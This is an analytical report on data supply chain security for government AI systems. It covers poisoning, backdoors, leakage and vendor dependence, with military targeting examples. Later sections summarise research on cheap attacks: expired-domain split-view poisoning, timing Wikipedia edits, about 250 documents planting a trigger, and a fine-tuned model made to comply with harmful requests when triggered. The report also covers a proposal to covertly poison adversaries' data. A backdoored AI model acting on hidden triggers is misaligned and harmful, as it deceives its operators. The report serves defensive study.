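# Secure data supply chains for government AI systems: how they fail and why they matter for national security

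## The data supply chain of a government AI system, link by link

Most AI systems that governments buy or build today learn their behaviour from examples rather than from rules written by programmers. The data supply chain of such a system consists of the parties and steps through which data reaches it. The chain begins at the sensor or web page where an item originates and runs through the people who label it, the company that trains a model on it, the documents that staff add later, and the deletion of old records. Anyone who can change the data can change how the system behaves, which is the premise of *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance that the US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote with five partner agencies from the United States, Australia, New Zealand and Britain.

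A secure data supply chain has four properties. The first three are ordinary goals of computer security. Integrity means that the data is trustworthy and that nobody has altered it without authority. Confidentiality means that only authorized people can see the data. Availability means that the agency can reach its data and its system when it needs them. The fourth property, traceability, is more important for AI. It is the ability to find out where an item of data came from and what anyone has done to it since. The record of that history is the item's provenance.

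Integrity is the hardest of the four to define. The US intelligence community's data lexicon, which the NSA guidance quotes, defines it broadly as the degree to which provenance and other evidence justify trust in the data, and narrowly, for data in transit, as the degree to which nobody has changed it unexpectedly. A doctored photograph that arrives exactly as its forger sent it meets only the narrow definition. Much of the available technology addresses integrity in this narrow sense. A hash is a short code, computed from a file, that changes if the file changes. A digital signature is a cryptographic mark showing who approved a file and that it has not changed since. With an AI bill of materials, a structured list of the datasets, models and software in an AI system, a buyer at least knows what to ask about.

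This section uses two hypothetical systems as examples. An intelligence agency runs an image recogniser that searches satellite and drone pictures for military vehicles. A civilian benefits agency runs a document assistant that uses the agency's manuals and the claimant's file to answer caseworkers' questions about a claim. Either could be part of a decision support system, which is software that analyses data and recommends actions to officials or commanders.

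### From collection to deletion

The recogniser's pictures come from the agency's own satellites and drones and from commercial imagery companies. The assistant's material consists of regulations and manuals, which the agency controls, and files submitted by claimants, which it does not control. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) treats every outside source as a dependency that can change without notice. An imagery company may revise how it cleans its pictures, and the change will enter the dataset unnoticed unless the agency recorded the state of the source on delivery. A new routing rule in the agency's software for moving files can also alter the make-up of a dataset, even if the sources stay the same.

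The next link is labelling, in which people or software mark what each item of training data shows. For the recogniser, the agency in this example hires a contractor to draw a box around each vehicle and label it "tank" or "lorry". The quality of the labels depends on the written instructions, the annotators, whom the contractor picks, and the rule for settling disagreements. For the assistant, labelling mostly means ranking a model's answers from best to worst, which workers hired by the vendor did before the agency signed a contract.

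Both systems start from a model that a vendor trained, and the vendor alone controls this link. A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, together with a program that uses them to turn an input into an output. At first the weights produce nonsense. Training software feeds in an example, compares the output with the right answer, adjusts the weights to shrink the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Afterwards the model can run without the examples, but their influence remains in the weights. A text model can learn by predicting the next word of existing text, so most of its examples need no labels. Companies can therefore train it on a web-scale dataset, a collection gathered from the open web that is too large for people to read through. The result is a foundation model, a large general-purpose model on which others build. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency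 Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) lists where the companies get their data: public datasets, their own crawling of the web, records of what users do in their products, licensed material, new material from paid workers, and synthetic data that other models generate.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, specialised dataset. The intelligence agency downloads a general image model and fine-tunes it on its labelled satellite pictures, on its own computers. The benefits agency fine-tunes the vendor's text model on a few thousand sample answers, in the vendor's cloud. Inspection largely stops being useful at this point. An engineer can read a training script or configuration file and work out what it does, but, as Cesarano and Monperrus point out, nobody can infer a trained model's behaviour from its weights.

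So the agency tests the model on examples that it kept out of training and counts the errors. Test data attracts less attention than training data, though it can be more sensitive. Sherman (2025), in *Securing data in the AI supply chain*, notes that an agency may save its most realistic and secret examples for this stage. He describes a hypothetical case in which officials try out a company's model on a cloud server, encrypt the traffic poorly, and lose their custom test set to a foreign intelligence service. A stolen test set for the recogniser would show which vehicles the agency most wants to find, and in what kind of picture.

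The document assistant has a link that the recogniser lacks, called retrieval, which means looking up documents when a user asks a question and giving them to the model as material for its answer. Software splits the manuals and files into passages, converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and stores these in a searchable index. When a caseworker asks about housing supplements, the software finds the closest passages and passes them to the model along with the question. The method is attractive because the agency can update the collection every day without changing the model. However, this also means that a false document can take effect as soon as it enters the index, without first going through a training run during which somebody might have checked it.

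The systems log questions, answers, retrieved passages and user ratings as they run. The assistant's logs contain claimants' personal details, and the vendor may hold those logs if it hosts the system. Engineers often feed such records back into training. The NSA and its partners therefore advise agencies to protect user feedback to the same standard as training data and to repeat validation whenever new data enters the model. They also advise that outputs should generally carry the same classification as the inputs, so a list of coordinates drawn from secret images is also secret.

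Deletion, the last link in the chain, is imperfect. An agency can overwrite a drive or destroy its decryption keys, but neither step changes the weights of a model already trained on the data. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), in guidance on AI supply chains, warns that attackers may be able to derive training data from a model even when it no longer has access to the originals. If an agency fine-tuned a model on a claimant's file, erasing the file does not remove whatever the model retained of it.

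### Three failures, and two things that resemble them

Poisoning is deliberately altering data so that a system that learns from it or reads it behaves as the attacker wants. Crude poisoning makes a model worse at everything. A subtler kind plants a backdoor, also called a trojan, which is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as a phrase or a visual mark. For example, a recogniser with a backdoor might find every tank except those with a certain pattern painted on the turret. Leakage is the exposure of sensitive data through a breach, a careless transfer or the outputs of a trained model. Dependence is reliance on a supplier that the government cannot inspect, control or quickly replace, and it is a risk even without an attacker. Poisoning damages integrity, leakage damages confidentiality, and dependence mostly threatens availability and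 traceability.

The table marks some of the points at which each failure can enter the two systems.

| Link | Image recogniser | Document assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Poisoning: someone at an imagery company alters scenes before delivery. Dependence: one company sells the only pictures of a region. | Poisoning: a claimant submits a file containing hidden instructions. Leakage: staff send files to the wrong recipient. |
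| Labelling | Poisoning: an annotator marks missile launchers as lorries. Leakage: the contractor's staff copy secret pictures. | Poisoning: paid raters favour a certain kind of wrong answer. |
| Pre-training | Poisoning: altered web images plant a backdoor. | Poisoning: altered web pages do the same. Dependence: only the vendor can examine the data. |
| Fine-tuning and retraining | Poisoning: an insider edits the training set. | Leakage: claimants' details pass into the weights. Poisoning: false user ratings steer the next version. |
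| Testing | Leakage: a stolen test set reveals the agency's targets. | Poisoning: an altered test set hides a fault. |
| Retrieval | Does not apply | Poisoning: a false manual page. Leakage: a caseworker receives passages from a file that he or she may not open. |
| Logs | Leakage: searches reveal what analysts are looking for. | Leakage: the vendor keeps questions that name claimants. |
| Deletion | Leakage: discarded drives still hold pictures. | Dependence: the agency has only the vendor's word that the records are gone. |

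A lot of bad data comes from innocent mistakes, such as a tired annotator mislabelling a picture or a clerk scanning the wrong page. In its guidance, the Australian Cyber Security Centre matches risks to data and models, where it can, to categories in the US government's catalogue of attacks on machine learning. For low-quality data, it enters "None (not an intentional attack)". The distinction matters because an error calls for better procedures and an attack calls for an investigation. But the data may not show which has happened, since a launcher labelled as a lorry looks the same whether the annotator was careless or bribed.

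Data drift is a gradual change in real-world inputs that makes a model less accurate without any attack. For example, a model trained on last year's data becomes less accurate when an army repaints its vehicles or parliament amends the benefit rules. The NSA guidance gives operators a rule of thumb that slow decline suggests drift, while an abrupt, dramatic change suggests that someone is trying to compromise the model. This is a sensible way to sort alarms at first, but it is not reliable enough for much more. One of the guidance's own examples of drift, a data feed that switches from miles to kilometres, would show up overnight. An attacker can also poison data slowly. A backdoor leaves performance normal until its trigger appears, so until then a monitor that watches for falling accuracy has nothing to detect.

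### Three maps of the same chain

Officials and analysts divide this chain in different ways, and the division an agency uses affects what it remembers to protect. The NSA and its partners divide it chronologically into six stages, taken from the risk framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US standards agency: plan and design, collect and process data, build and use the model, verify and validate, deploy and use, operate and monitor. They list the risks that apply at each stage, with supply-chain risks at all six, malicious modification from data collection onward, and drift at the last two. The guidance recommends ten practices and gives drift a full section, whereas the Australian-led text mentions it only in passing. It also includes security work in the planning stage, before any data exists.

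The Australian Cyber Security Centre published its guidance in October 2025 and updated it in March 2026. Seven agencies, from Canada, Singapore, South Korea, Japan, New Zealand, Britain and the United States, co-sealed it. The guidance sorts the chain by component: training data, model, software, infrastructure, hardware and third-party services. It therefore covers attacks that have little to do with what the data contains. A saved model file can carry malicious code that runs when an engineer opens it, and so can one of the many software libraries around the model. The section on third-party services, which also appears in NCSC-NZ's edition of the guidance, *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, suggests contract terms that restrict a supplier's use of the customer's data for training, grant audit rights and set continuity requirements. None of the three maps treats dependence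 as a separate risk, but these terms come closest to addressing it.

Justin Sherman's map, drawn for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, in September 2025, has seven components: training data, testing data, models, model architectures (the layout through which data flows inside a model), model weights, application programming interfaces and software development kits. The last two are code, and Sherman includes them because they carry data between a model and its users. He wants to stop policymakers from focusing on one component at a time, as he thinks they did first with the quantity of training data and then with weights. He also argues that many of the risks are ordinary data risks. His map gives testing data the attention it deserves, which the other two maps do not. He deliberately leaves out human talent, computing power and AI agents (systems that act with some independence).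 Leaving out people is a real weakness for the recogniser, because the map then omits its annotators.

None of the three lists has a separate entry for the retrieval collection. The Australian-led guidance mentions knowledge bases and warns that a model can treat part of its data as an instruction. But a benefits agency that worked through any of these lists could easily miss the retrieval collection, which is the one link where members of the public can insert documents. Cesarano and Monperrus do separate retrieval from training data, and theirs is the better starting point for a system like the document assistant.

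### What sets governments apart

Banks and hospitals have data supply chains too, and much of the guidance would serve them equally well. Governments differ partly in the adversaries they face. A foreign intelligence service can wait years for a result and has the means to buy into a supplier or place an employee there, which a criminal looking for quick money would seldom do. How often states have actually poisoned training data is less clear. The Australian Cyber Security Centre cites joint reporting as confirmation that adversaries are already doing it, but doesn't name a case.

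The two systems also use different data. The recogniser is trained on classified pictures, whose exposure could reveal how the agency collects them. The assistant reads files that people had to hand over to receive money they live on, and claimants who distrust the benefits agency have no other agency to go to.

Government systems also stay in use for a long time. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, asked 24 agencies for their legacy systems most in need of modernisation and scored the 69 that they named. In GAO's *Information Technology* (2025), the 11 worst were between 23 and 60 years old, and seven were running with known cybersecurity vulnerabilities. The audit deliberately singled out extreme cases, and it covered legacy computing rather than AI. Still, agencies planned to spend 79 percent of their 2025 technology budgets on operating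 and maintaining existing systems. An image recogniser that stays in service for half as long as the youngest of those 11 systems could still be in use after its labelling contractor has closed, and the records of who labelled what would have to survive without the firm that made them.

The buyer rarely sees the vendor's data. In 2025 Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of public disclosure, and the average was about 41, down from 58 a year earlier, partly because the indicators were tougher. Disclosure about training data has been poor in every edition, according to Stanford CRFM's summary of the results, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Scores ranged from 95 for IBM to 14 for xAI and Midjourney, and companies that sell mainly to other businesses disclosed far more about their inputs than the rest, so an agency that cares about this has some choice of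 supplier. It may also learn more under contract than the public does. But the Index's standard is modest. For most kinds of data, companies are expected to name only their five largest sources, and an attacker could use a smaller one. The NSA and its partners advise buyers to obtain a certificate that the training data contained no *known* compromised data, but a company could sign this in good faith without having checked.

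## The strategic argument: what corrupted data could do to a state

Data poisoning interests security analysts mainly because it might let one state steer another's decisions without breaking into any systems. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026) gives the fullest version of this argument. The Institute for National Security Studies, an Israeli think tank, published the memorandum as part of a project that Israel's cyber directorate and defence ministry support. The argument has several steps, set out below, and each is a factual claim that needs its own kind of evidence.

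1. Officials and commanders act on the outputs of AI systems. The evidence would be records of use, and experiments on what people do when the output is wrong.
2. Those outputs depend on data from outside the government. To show this for a particular system, somebody has to list its datasets, its base model and the documents it retrieves.
3. Outsiders can alter that data cheaply. Somebody has to try it under realistic conditions and count the cost.
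4. An adversary can therefore change a state's decisions without breaching a protected system. The best evidence would be a case, or at least a full rehearsal, in which altered public data changed a working system's output and then somebody's decision.

The fourth step doesn't follow from the other three alone. The altered data must also survive filtering, training and testing, and push the output in a direction that helps the attacker. The first three steps must all be true of the same system. People may act on the image recogniser's output within minutes, but much of its data comes from the intelligence agency's own satellites. The document assistant takes in files from anyone who claims a benefit, but one wrong answer about housing supplements does not threaten a state.

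### Influence without a break-in

Hershkovitz contrasts poisoning with the older methods of hacking and propaganda. A hacker usually needs access to a protected system, and a propagandist needs people to see the message. A poisoner may need neither, since the victim might see the altered material only as a summary, a search result or a recommendation. He writes that defence and intelligence agencies frequently fine-tune public foundation models, so a fault planted in a public model can end up inside a classified one. The same fault could reach many agencies at once if they all build on that model.

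The memorandum describes how a corrupted source can mislead both an AI model and the person checking its work. An analyst who doubts an AI summary will normally look the matter up. If the model learned from a doctored encyclopaedia article and the analyst consults the same article, the check will confirm the error. Hershkovitz's example is the Pravda network, a Russian-linked set of websites whose material has reached Wikipedia. He does not say how often such overlap happens. It is probably a bigger problem for civilian agencies and analysts of public information than for an intelligence officer who also has intercepts and agents' reports.

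Hershkovitz also describes dormant poisoning, in which a backdoor is triggered by something that occurs only in wartime, such as a certain kind of radio interference. Peacetime testing would never set it off. He argues that this undermines deterrence, because a government cannot threaten to punish an attack it hasn't noticed. When the fault does appear, it may look like ordinary drift.

This argument is persuasive about the defender's uncertainty, but the attacker is uncertain too. Someone who poisoned a public dataset two years ago cannot easily find out whether the trigger survived fine-tuning, or whether the agency has since bought a different model. A state would therefore be unwise to build a war plan around a dormant backdoor, though planting one might take little enough effort to be worth trying.

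Suspicion of poisoned data can do damage even if no poisoning has succeeded. Hershkovitz expects leaders who doubt their systems to slow down, overrule them or stop using them. *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* (Kunertova, 2026) adds that accidental failures in complex military systems are hard to distinguish from foreign interference. A commander might therefore abandon a sound system after a few such failures, and an adversary could encourage this by spreading rumours of tampering.

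The memorandum is weaker on evidence that any of this has happened to a government. Its four main cases are Microsoft's Tay chatbot, which users corrupted in 2016; manipulations of Wikipedia and the image dataset LAION; the Pravda network; and a study of poisoned data on doses of the drug warfarin. None shows poisoned data changing an official decision. Hershkovitz also uses the well-known experiment with stickers on a stop sign to illustrate how a trigger activates latent poisoning. But in the study he cites, the stickers fooled models trained on unaltered data.

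Bresnick and Probasco (2026) argue in *The Data Is the Target* that military reliance on AI to analyze large amounts of data makes data corruption a possible military strategy, one that could also profoundly affect civilian uses of data. They point to decision support systems in the United States, Russia, China and Israel, and to reports that Iran has used commercial AI models to find and target American bases. The Iranian example suggests that a state can come to depend on outside data without building its own system.

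### The decisions already involved

In *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) sort the jobs of military decision support systems into situational awareness (such as mapping friendly and enemy forces), planning and execution (such as choosing targets and pairing them with weapons), and prediction (such as forecasting political unrest or the outcome of a battle). They are most sceptical of prediction. They note that few combat models, apart from those based on physics, have ever been adequately validated. An army that doesn't know how accurate its forecasts are would have trouble noticing that someone had made them worse.

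*AI Decision Support Systems*, by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, describes how a targeting system of this kind might work. The software combines intercepted messages, satellite pictures and social media posts into a ranked list of targets, each with its sources, a confidence level and an estimate of harm to civilians. An analyst picks a target, and the software proposes aircraft and munitions. If the target starts to move, the analyst asks for new options and gets one with a larger blast radius and a revised estimate of civilian harm. A person authorises every strike, but the software determines which options that person sees. The Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, does not cover such systems.

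The best-documented example is the American Maven Smart System. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that about 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people during the invasion of Iraq. In the 2026 war against Iran, US Central Command reportedly used Maven to get information to senior commanders in minutes, which had once taken hours or days. Rosen and Anderson-Samways write that Maven reportedly includes Claude, a commercial model made by Anthropic. NATO announced in August 2026 that its own version had reached full operational capability (*Strategy and AI, Part I*, Military Strategy Magazine, 2026). Ukraine uses Delta and other systems to combine and search battlefield sensor data.

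Israel's use of the Gospel and Lavender systems in Gaza is more disputed. Early reports said that operators had only seconds to approve a target. Kahn and colleagues think these reports were probably wrong, and that the results reflected the level of confidence that Israeli commanders had chosen to accept. If commanders set a low threshold on purpose, their policy lets errors in the data reach the battlefield, and how quickly operators approve targets would make little difference.

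There is good evidence that armed forces use these systems in lethal decisions, although much of what the public knows about Iran comes from press reports. The speed and volume of AI targeting raise the stakes. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, imagines a human team that finds 100 lawful targets in a year and an AI system that finds 50 in a day. His concern is that armies will destroy more simply because they can, but a consistent error in the training data would also repeat at that pace. Critics told a hearing in Washington in September 2026 that AI targeting may move faster than humans can check it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

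### What people do with wrong advice

A person who approves each recommendation is a safeguard only if they can spot a bad one. People can err by relying too much on a machine (automation bias) or by rejecting its good advice (algorithm aversion). Two recent experiments suggest that much of the legal and ethical literature is too simple in assuming that soldiers will show automation bias.

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public from nine countries who had taken the same test in 2022. The members of the public were all 25 or younger and had some university education. Participants saw ten pictures of aircraft and had ten or seven seconds to judge from the wings and tail whether each was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, which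 the researchers had made right or wrong at random. Participants could keep or change their answer.

The main results come from the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 percent of the rounds with advice, compared with 9.0 percent for the public. In rounds where the AI was wrong, the figures were 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public, after adjusting for age, sex, skill and attitudes to AI. However, the public is a weak comparison group because its average score in the practice rounds was 52 percent, barely better than guessing, while the cadets averaged 77 percent.

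Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of rounds, and infer that aversion was much more common than bias. This figure looks inflated. The advice was correct in about half of the rounds, so a 45 percent rate would mean that cadets rejected almost nine in ten correct suggestions. More likely, the count includes rounds in which a cadet already had the right answer and had nothing to change. The researchers concede that they cannot fully separate distrust of the AI from cadets' confidence in their first answers.

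Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested and trained for the task. Trusting a well-tested system more is normally sensible, but a model backdoored through poisoned data also performs well in testing, so its supplier could sincerely describe it the same way.

The other study, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), used serving personnel and a more realistic task. Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of a real targeting system and used it in two experiments. The sample was 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the AI system, especially if many civilians might die. The gap disappeared when participants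 received more detailed information. Shereshevsky reports no sign of automation bias, but warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

The result is reassuring about blind trust, but it concerns which source people prefer. Soldiers who distrust a machine may still fail to notice when it is wrong. The extra detail could even help an attacker. If the details shown to an officer come from the same corrupted data as the recommendation, they will make a false target look well supported. Researchers writing for the Australian Army Research Centre, who observed people's choices in realistic simulations, suggest that users may ignore an AI tool's data altogether.

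Kahn and colleagues could not test errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine raised no alarm. An article in War on the Rocks (2026) makes a similar distinction between a commander who picks the wrong target from several on the software's advice and one who never sees the alternatives because the software has removed them. The lack of evidence on errors of omission is a serious gap for the image recogniser. If a backdoor makes it overlook a tank, the analyst receives no bad advice to reject and just sees a picture of an empty field, or more likely never opens the picture.

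Neither experiment used poisoned data or tested caseworkers, who might trust a document assistant more than an officer trusts a targeting system. A war game could do both by having officials work for several days from a system that somebody had secretly corrupted. Hershkovitz lists such war games among the research still needed.

### Old controls and two exceptions

Sherman thinks policymakers are wrong to treat AI data as something wholly new, a mistake he calls AI exceptionalism. It makes AI seem separate from the cloud and telecommunications systems it runs on, and encourages officials to seek new answers to questions that security engineers settled decades ago. An agency can address the familiar risks of theft and exposure with encryption, access controls, offline storage and continuous monitoring, which are all in existing standards from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology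 and the International Organization for Standardization. For the intelligence agency, these measures address the theft of its test pictures and most other leaks.

Kunertova reaches a similar view of military systems. She finds that their vulnerabilities are of the same kind as existing cyber risks, but that the consequences are larger once commanders depend on the software. She judges that people, who can fall for phishing and other tricks, are still the most vulnerable element.

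Sherman grants two exceptions. The first is poisoned training data, which he thinks access controls and encryption would not adequately address, because the remedy is to filter out the bad examples. The second is the neural backdoor, which an attacker can insert through the training data or by tampering with the model's architecture. For this he recommends testing how the network behaves. These exceptions are the core of Hershkovitz's argument, so the two disagree less than they first appear to. Sherman mostly disputes that leakage is a new problem, and he accepts that poisoning is one.

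He may concede slightly too much. How new a problem poisoning is depends on where in the chain it happens. Access controls help against an employee who wants to relabel missile launchers in the agency's own training set, but they are useless against someone who poisons their own web page, since that person is allowed to edit it.

The same is true of the second and third steps of the strategic argument. Outside data clearly matters for any system built on a commercial foundation model. Experiments have shown that altering a small share of a web-scale dataset can be cheap, but this does not mean an attacker could cheaply gain access to a government's satellite images.

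An adversary could also influence the specialised training images by changing what the satellite photographs. The Modern War Institute points out that analysts cannot verify every picture in a training set of enemy armoured vehicles, and compares poisoning with Operation Quicksilver, an Allied deception before the invasion of Normandy. Chinese companies already sell suitable equipment. Defense One (2025) describes camouflage that hides radar, infrared and visual signatures, and full-scale inflatable decoys of radar vehicles with remotely controlled moving parts. A satellite picture of such a decoy is authentic, so it would pass hash and signature checks. If a labeller marks the decoy as a real radar, the error enters the training set without anyone touching the agency's network. Using decoys costs far more than editing a web page, and may only fool the system at the time, without corrupting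 its training data. Still, it is the most plausible way for an outsider to influence the recogniser's specialised data.

### The proposal to poison other states' data

Some American military thinkers want to exploit this weakness in adversaries' systems. In the Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer, argues that the United States should secretly poison the training data of Chinese and Russian military AI in peacetime, so that their systems misidentify American equipment or misread the battlefield. He argues that even if the adversary keeps using a damaged system, doubt about it will cause hesitation and mistakes. The views are his own, not US policy, but the broader aim has support. Atlantic Council (2026) calls it essential to counter adversaries' command, sensing and targeting systems before a conflict begins.

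Conti's views on how to carry out poisoning complicate the strategic argument. He considers a compromised engineer working for the adversary the surest method, though he admits it is also the hardest and riskiest. He also suggests placing agents in laboratories, procurement contractors and data repositories, which, like recruiting an engineer, is traditional espionage. If the most committed advocate of poisoning would rather recruit an insider than edit public data, influence without a breach is probably less dependable than the fourth step implies.

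Hershkovitz cites Conti's post, among other works, as evidence for claims about target recognition, satellites, logistics and dormant poisoning. Conti reports no tests or cases, so these citations show only that both writers find the same effects plausible.

Conti proposes Title 50 of the US Code as the legal basis for such operations. Under Title 50, covert action requires a formal finding by the president and notification of Congress. These rules determine who in Washington must approve an operation, but not whether it would violate another country's sovereignty, which Conti does not discuss. He recommends following the principles of the law of armed conflict as a matter of policy, although he does not think they strictly bind peacetime operations. Under those principles, planners would target only military systems, seek a concrete military advantage and avoid excessive harm to civilians.

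The last of these is difficult to apply because a planner who cannot predict a poisoned system's errors cannot easily estimate the harm they would cause. Conti says that poisoning can only make misidentification more likely, not guarantee it. A recogniser that has learned to mistake American tanks for something else might also mistake a bus for an American tank, which could lead the adversary to attack civilians. Conti proposes using triggers that work only in narrow military circumstances. He accepts that an adversary whose corrupted system killed civilians might blame the United States.

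He also acknowledges the risk of retaliation, to which he thinks the United States is particularly exposed because its military relies on open-source, commercial and foreign datasets. A victim's response is hard to predict. Kunertova's study, done with the office of NATO's chief scientist, included a workshop at which experts ranked responses to an imaginary attack by AI-enabled drones in the Baltic region. They preferred diplomacy and electronic warfare to missile strikes and cyber operations. She concludes that escalation depends on the target, the damage and the casualties, not on whether AI was involved. By that reasoning, a poisoned logistics model would provoke a far weaker response than a poisoned targeting model that caused a massacre. However, the workshop scenario was an open attack. A state that discovers a backdoor in peacetime has to guess what else the attacker has altered,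 and may assume the worst.

Conti's reply is weakest on the harm to shared data. He acknowledges that poisoning could erode global trust in AI, but argues that national security justifies it. If American agents altered a public image collection because a Chinese laboratory used it, American hospitals and allied armies could download the same files. A narrow trigger would limit the damage, but the altered images would remain in the collection. The government could warn its own agencies to avoid the collection, but each warning would make the secret harder to keep, and everyone who wasn't warned would keep training on the poisoned data.

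## Experiments that poison training data and retrieved documents

The third step of the strategic argument, that outsiders can cheaply alter the data behind a government system, is the easiest to test in a laboratory. Most early research on poisoning assumed that the attacker could change the training set, and measured the damage. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examined how a stranger could get bad data into a large dataset in the first place.

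### Expired web addresses and scheduled snapshots

Many large image datasets are published as lists of web addresses and captions, for reasons of storage, privacy and copyright, and each user downloads the images separately. Website owners sometimes let their domain registrations lapse, and then anyone can buy the domains. The buyer can put different images at the listed addresses, so later users train on images that the dataset's maintainers never saw, paired with the original captions. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning.

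At 2023 prices, a buyer could have controlled roughly 40,000 images, or 0.01 percent of LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million captioned images, for 60 US dollars a year. For 1,000 dollars, a buyer could have controlled 0.1 percent of another list, COYO-700M, on the day it was released, because some of its web addresses had lapsed during the nearly one year it took to compile.

To test whether such small shares matter, the researchers replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025 percent of the total, and trained a model on it. They had chosen one picture in advance, and the model misclassified it in the way they wanted 60 percent of the time. Making a model misread one chosen picture does not show that poisoning could make it overlook every tank in an army.

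They also bought some of the lapsed addresses, served nothing from them, and counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They searched two of the datasets for signs of earlier poisoning attempts and found none.

Wikipedia publishes snapshots of all its articles on a fixed schedule, and AI developers train on them. Volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, but if the software copies a page before they fix it, the false text stays in that snapshot. An attacker who knows when this will happen can edit the page just beforehand, which is called frontrunning. Carlini and colleagues could usually predict the time to within about half an hour, and about a third of the corrections they studied took longer than an hour. They estimated from this that an attacker could poison 6.5 percent of the English Wikipedia.

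The researchers did not edit any Wikipedia pages, and their estimate leaves out Wikipedia's limits on rapid editing and its blocks on abusive users, which they say would probably keep an attacker from reaching that figure. For other languages, the median estimate was 8.2 percent and the highest was 25.3 percent, partly because smaller editions are quicker to copy, which makes it easier to predict when an article will be copied. This should matter to intelligence agencies that work in less common languages, since datasets in those languages tend to rely more on Wikipedia.

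The NSA's 2025 guidance repeats all three figures ($60, $1,000 and 6.5 percent) and calls both techniques reasonably straightforward. It leaves out the caveat about blocks and editing limits, so a reader could easily think that someone has actually achieved the 6.5 percent.

The maintainers of six image datasets responded to the research by publishing hashes of their images, and the researchers added an optional hash check to the most popular downloading tool. The check also rejects many harmless images. In one older dataset, 2.9 million of the original images were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched their hashes, mostly because website owners had resized or re-encoded the rest. Three datasets released after the first version of the paper had no hashes. Wikimedia acknowledged the weakness in its snapshots, but Carlini and colleagues report no change to the snapshot schedule.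 The 60-dollar figure is therefore a 2023 price for particular lists and is not a reliable estimate of what it would cost to poison a commercial model today.

### Why a bigger corpus may not help

A text model learns from tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its size is the number of its weights, or parameters. Until 2025, experiments usually assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed share of the training text, such as 0.1 percent. On that assumption, the largest models looked fairly safe, because they train on so much text that an attacker would have to plant an enormous amount to reach that share.

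*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested the assumption. The researchers came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute (a government body), Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. They also trained extra versions of some of the smaller models on half or twice that amount. The training sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each set and ran every combination three times, producing 72 models.

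The researchers implanted a deliberately simple behaviour: the model was supposed to produce gibberish when the trigger phrase appeared and write normally otherwise. They measured this by perplexity, a score of how unpredictable a text is, where a rise of 50 points meant visibly damaged text. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the rise exceeded 200 points at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

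The arithmetic is simple. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. Dividing by the size of the corpus gives their share:

| Training corpus | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed to fill 0.1 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 12 billion tokens (600-million-parameter model) | 0.0035 percent | about 7,000 |
| 260 billion tokens (13-billion-parameter model) | 0.00016 percent | about 155,000 |
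| 15 trillion tokens (hypothetical) | 0.0000028 percent | about 8.9 million |

Collecting more text would protect a company if an attacker had to poison a fixed share of the training data, but not if the attacker needs only a fixed number of documents. In that case, a larger crawl may even increase the risk, because it takes in more pages that strangers can write on. The last row of the table is only an illustration, since nobody has run the experiment at that scale.

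In another series of runs, the researchers taught a half-trained version of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, to switch from English to German after a trigger. Success again depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. Whether they made up 0.1 percent or 5 percent of the data made little difference. Packing many poisoned examples into the same training step made them somewhat less effective, but this helps defenders little, because an outsider's documents would be spread thinly anyway.

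The finding applies to backdoors, whereas the harm from crude poisoning, which makes a model worse at everything, seems to depend on the share of training text that is poisoned. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted increasing fractions of the training text and measured the relative rise in perplexity on clean text. The rise Δ roughly followed a power law, Δ ≈ C·εᵃ, where ε is the poisoned share and C and a are constants fitted to the data. Both constants grew with model size and shifted as training went on. A state would therefore need a great deal of bad text to make a commercial model worse in general, but could plant a backdoor with very little.

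### Fine-tuning, and the trouble with dilution

Agencies often control fine-tuning themselves, but contractors often write the datasets, which are much smaller than those used for pretraining. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct so that a trigger made it comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Raising the number of harmless examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed the number of poisoned examples they needed. They also used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to make GPT-3.5 Turbo switch languages after a trigger. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples gave a success rate above 80 percent, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

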